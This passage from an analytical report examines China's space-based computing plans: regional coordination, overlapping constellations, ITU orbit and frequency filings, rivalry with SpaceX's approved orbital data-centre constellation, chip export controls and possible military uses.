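ADA Space has the most ambitious plan based on this kind of demand. Global Times reports that the company wants about 1,000 satellites and commercial operations by 2030, and 2,800 satellites by 2035, with more than 95 per cent of the network devoted to running trained AI models. Some of those models would presumably analyse satellite data, but using the network's full capacity would probably also require customers who could use a data centre on the ground instead.

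### Coordination or duplication?

The best example of coordination is an agreement among four places around Beijing. In September, Yizhuang, Xiong'an, Langfang and Tianjin's economic development zone proposed a "space computing corridor". According to Zhu's *事关太空算力，四地倡议共建产业长廊* (2026), Yizhuang would make rockets and satellites, Xiong'an would work with the state satellite internet company based there, Langfang would link satellites to its data centres, and Tianjin would contribute its supercomputing centre.

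This division is sensible, but it was easy to agree on because each place keeps what it already has and none gave up a project. Haidian isn't part of the corridor, so the agreement doesn't resolve the overlap within Beijing.

There is more duplication among the constellations. The plans for ADA Space, Three-Body, Xingshu, Space String and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications' Tiansuan add up to about 6,100 satellites. This total may count some satellites twice, because ADA Space builds for Three-Body, but it leaves out Pearl, Nebula and Orbital Chenguang. China launched 371 satellites in 2025. At that rate, it would need more than 16 years to launch 6,100, even if it launched no others.

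Work on standards also overlaps. The CAICT committee, the Haidian centre and CAICT's joint laboratory in Beijing are all working on them, and China Mobile wants common standards for space and ground under 6G. CAICT's involvement in two of these efforts should help coordinate them, and MIIT could use its planned guide to choose between competing proposals.

On balance, the state has coordinated meetings and research better than construction. Several cities are backing their own constellations, and no published report shows a central body deciding which ones should go ahead. MIIT could make that decision through frequency permissions, and CNSA could do so through launch licences or its own constellation. The banks may make it first, because most of the credit is still unspent and they can refuse to lend to projects that can't find customers.

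## How far is the policy a response to the United States?

Competition with the United States helps explain why Chinese officials promoted space computing so publicly in 2026, but much of the work began earlier. The university-run Tiansuan constellation dates from 2021, and Three-Body's first satellites reached orbit in May 2025. The state contractor CASC announced its plans for "space digital-intelligence infrastructure" on 29 January 2026, a day before the American company SpaceX applied to launch orbital data centres. CASC can't have been reacting to the application, though Google had already published its plans and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had been promoting the idea that month.

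### Signs of rivalry

The most direct evidence from the ministry is Zhao Ce's remark, as translated by GMT8 Press, that the layout of future industries had become "the focus of competition among countries". He did not name any country, and Chinese officials could say the same about quantum computing or 6G.

Reporters and academics were more direct. Zhou began Xinhua's report on the April conference with several recent developments, including Musk's prediction that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. Seven weeks before Zhao's speech, two researchers at Fudan University described SpaceX's merger with Musk's AI company, xAI, as part of a contest for control of computing in space (Li and Yao, 2026, *The New Struggle for Space-Based Compute Sovereignty*).

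If alarm at SpaceX were driving the policy, China would probably have set targets or committed central funds. The five-year plan doesn't name space computing, but this is weak evidence because most of it was drafted before SpaceX's application. MIIT's sector plan is better evidence because it appeared seven months after the application, and in it the ministry promised only to "explore" the technology.

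### Filing for orbits and frequencies

Rivalry is easier to see in the competition for orbits and radio frequencies, which are limited. Satellites that use the same frequencies in similar orbits can interfere with one another. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, manages this risk through filings, in which a government describes an operator's planned satellites, orbits and frequencies. Later applicants generally have to coordinate with earlier ones, though a filing doesn't confer ownership of an orbit.

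Priority also expires if the operator doesn't launch in time. IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* gives the deadlines as seven years for the first satellite and 14 for the whole constellation. China Daily reported that systems must also pass a technical review before their rights are secure (Cheng and Ma, 2026, *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion*).

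By the end of 2025, Chinese organisations had filed for about 203,000 satellites, but only 1,166 Chinese-made satellites were in orbit, according to a listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site. At the 2025 rate of 371 satellites a year, launching 203,000 would take about 550 years. Launching them all in 14 years would require about 14,500 a year, 39 times the 2025 rate.

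One new organisation, the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation, filed for 193,428 of the satellites, in two constellations of equal size. Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, reports that its members include universities and companies, and that it registered in China only on 30 December 2025, around the time of the filings. *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) concludes that filings on this scale are not a near-term deployment plan, and the launch figures support this conclusion. Filing costs much less than building satellites. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, and nobody expected it to launch them soon.

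China's radio regulation centre called the filings a routine step that operators must complete two to seven years before launch, according to Alta Grove. The filings were unusually large, however. In another China Daily article, Cheng and Ma called them a "decisive push" for orbits and spectrum as competition between major powers intensified. At about the same time, Beijing was accusing SpaceX of crowding shared orbital resources, according to a report carried by the news aggregator Feedbagel.

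China's satellite filings are weak evidence about space computing. IEEE ComSoc says the two giant constellations are meant for broadband, data relay and positioning, though few details are confirmed. Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, is therefore the more likely rival. The number of satellites in the filings has since grown to 244,000, according to Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026).

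Computing constellations need frequencies too, and the best orbits for orbital data centres are more crowded than orbital space as a whole. Chinese and American designers both want the sunlit dawn-dusk orbits. An ITU filing protects an operator's frequencies there but doesn't keep other satellites away. If one company fills these orbits first, later operators will find it harder to avoid collisions, so Chinese planners have reason to worry about SpaceX even if they doubt that orbital data centres will be profitable.

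### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX asked to operate up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, linked mainly by laser to one another and to Starlink. The US communications regulator the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) also records that the company wanted exemptions from the usual deployment deadlines and from the bond that operators post to guarantee that they will build.

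The FCC approved the constellation, now named Starmind, on 25 November 2026. The approved orbits reach only 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The approval requires SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10 per cent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

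The first deadline is easy to meet, but the last would require launching half a million satellites in two years, or about 680 a day. Like the Chinese filings, the approval is therefore a limit on launches rather than a forecast. FCC chairman Brendan Carr was blunter about rivalry than Zhao, saying Starmind and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence".

In June, SpaceX presented a design for a satellite called AI1, which would have an average of 120 kilowatts for computing and be built at a new factory in Texas (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). By August, Musk was describing a version with 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, which would carry a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI chips. He said it would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027. In its share prospectus, filed three months earlier, SpaceX had projected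 deployment "as early as 2028" (Ehsan, 2026, *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*).

The plan depends on Starship, a two-stage rocket designed to be fully reusable. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight, but an engine shut down early and SpaceX cut the mission short (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). On the next flight, in November, the spacecraft spent more than 20 hours in orbit and returned to the launch tower, whose mechanical arms caught it for the first time. The booster missed its planned catch and came down in the Gulf of Mexico (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026).

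Each flight deployed 26 Starlink satellites. Amazon, which has a rival internet constellation, told the FCC that SpaceX would need to replace about 550 computing satellites a day, which implies a working life of five years. At 26 satellites per flight, replacements alone would take about 21 Starship launches a day. The number could be higher, since the computing satellites measure 70 to 75 metres and may take up more room than Starlink satellites.

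Musk's statements about cost are much more confident than his company's. At Davos in January, according to The Next Web, he said space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, and that solar power there was ten times cheaper because it needed no batteries. Satellites can do without batteries only in orbits with constant sunlight, and SpaceX's application also included orbits inclined at 30 degrees, where they would need them. In April, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that SpaceX had warned investors that its orbital computing relied on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable. Companies exaggerate risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Musk has been no more precise in public, telling one audience that computing in orbit would make sense once launch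 costs fell "to a low number".

SpaceX is also investing in data centres on the ground, which is a reason to treat the rhetoric about space computing with caution. According to Griessel, it wants 5 to 10 gigawatts of them by 2027. Providing the same capacity in orbit would take roughly 42,000 to 83,000 satellites of 120 kilowatts each.

Other American projects are smaller or at an earlier stage. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied for approval for 51,600 satellites. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip in orbit in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. Smith cites a list of nine companies with orbital data centre projects, five of them American, but the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's application.

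### Different starting points

SpaceX presents orbital computing as a way around limits on the ground. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which replied to critics of its application, it said it aimed to meet surging demand for AI computing with solar energy and radiative cooling. Chinese projects more often start with data that satellites have already collected. Ling drew this contrast in the South China Morning Post when Shanghai's Xingshu constellation was announced in July.

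The contrast doesn't hold for every Chinese project. Xingshu itself plans to rent out computing by the hour. Yang's June article describes China Mobile's aim as "airdropping" computing power to every corner of the Earth, and Orbital Chenguang wants gigawatt data centres by 2035. According to Science and Technology Daily, Yu Guobin of CNSA, the agency studying a state constellation, gave the limits of ground data centres as his first reason for space computing, which is close to SpaceX's argument.

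Different shortages may explain the contrast better than different philosophies. American companies have cheap rockets and good chips, but they often wait years for a grid connection. China has plenty of electricity but lacks reusable rockets and the best chips. It makes sense for China to start with processing satellite images, which requires few launches and only modest computers. If Chinese launch prices fell sharply, more Chinese companies would probably adopt SpaceX's aims.

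### Is China in the "first tier"?

Ma reported that Xie Lina of CAICT placed China in the global "first tier" for both engineering practice and the speed of commercial deployment. She had good evidence for the first claim. Three-Body had linked six computing satellites and run a shared task on three of them, while most American projects had not gone beyond single test satellites or applications.

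On the wider measures, China is well behind.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit | 1,166 Chinese-made, end of 2025 | About 10,000 from Starlink alone, March 2026 |
| Launches in 2025 | 92 | More than 160 by SpaceX's Falcon 9 alone |
| Rocket reuse | Two first stages recovered, none reflown | Falcon 9 first stages fly again routinely |
| Power for computing | 200 kW planned for Orbital Chenguang's whole first constellation | 175 kW planned for one SpaceX satellite |

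China has a long way to go in deploying satellites, as its internet constellations show. Thousand Sails, one of Starlink's main Chinese competitors, had launched 162 satellites by May 2026, according to MIIT's radio bureau (Wang, 2026, *商业航天发射频繁 技术资本共振迎密集催化期*).

The computing power in orbit is small on both sides. Three-Body's first 12 satellites are rated at a combined 5 quadrillion operations a second. Two or three H100s, the chip Starcloud launched, would roughly match that if the ratings count the same kind of operation. The six more powerful computers that ADA Space launched in October are each rated at about one H100. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so even China's most powerful orbital computers are some way behind the chips now in data centres.

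"First tier" is therefore a fair description, but the standard is low because few countries are competing. Ma mentions only Russia, which is upgrading the computing in its satellite networks, and Japan, which is focusing on processing Earth observation data. China could be a distant second to the United States and still belong in the first tier. The claim that commercial deployment is fast is harder to defend, because Chinese constellations have few known paying customers.

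### Chips and export controls

The United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has revised the rules several times. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but he excluded the newer Blackwell generation and the Rubin generation, which SpaceX plans to launch into space. Older American rules also keep satellite parts and radiation-hardened chips from China.

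The export controls on AI chips are a bigger handicap in orbit than on the ground. A Chinese data centre can make up for less efficient chips by using more of them and more electricity, which China has. On a satellite, a chip that needs twice the power for the same work also needs about twice the solar panel and radiator area, all of which has to be launched. The controls are therefore a reason for China to keep large-scale AI computing on the ground.

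The controls affect in-orbit processing less because it can use older chips, but they still give China a reason to develop its own suppliers. Zhao promised work on radiation-resistant chips, and the Beijing Municipal Government lists "space-native computing chips" first among the research areas of the city's new innovation centre. American policy has probably strengthened this part of the programme, although China's ministries would favour domestic chips anyway.

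### Security uses

Chinese officials have said little in public about military uses of space computing. At the April conference, the closest they came was Zhao's remarks on resisting interference, which may include jamming, and the engineer Yang Liang's on data security. The five-year plan has a sentence on space defence and calls for protecting internet constellations, but neither passage mentions computing satellites.

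The claim about jamming makes technical sense. If an adversary jammed a satellite's radio link until only 1,000 bits a second got through, a 10-gigabyte image would take about two and a half years to send, but a 10-kilobyte alert would take 80 seconds. This advantage is the same whether the alert is about a forest fire or a warship. Laser links also help, because their narrow beams are hard to jam from outside.

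Analysts draw broader conclusions from the plan and the industry. In *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Nishanth P reads the plan as prioritising AI, autonomous systems and networked information infrastructure for China's armed forces. Computing satellites would fit that description, but the inference is about military modernisation in general. *A Match Made Under Heaven*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links private rocket companies such as LandSpace to military-civil fusion and argues that reusable rockets could speed up the deployment of Chinese space infrastructure. That argument would apply to any satellite the rockets carried.

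The defence ties of MIIT and CNSA make military use plausible. But SpaceX also has a military version of Starlink, Starshield, so such links are normal for large satellite networks. No public Chinese document assigns a computing constellation to the armed forces.
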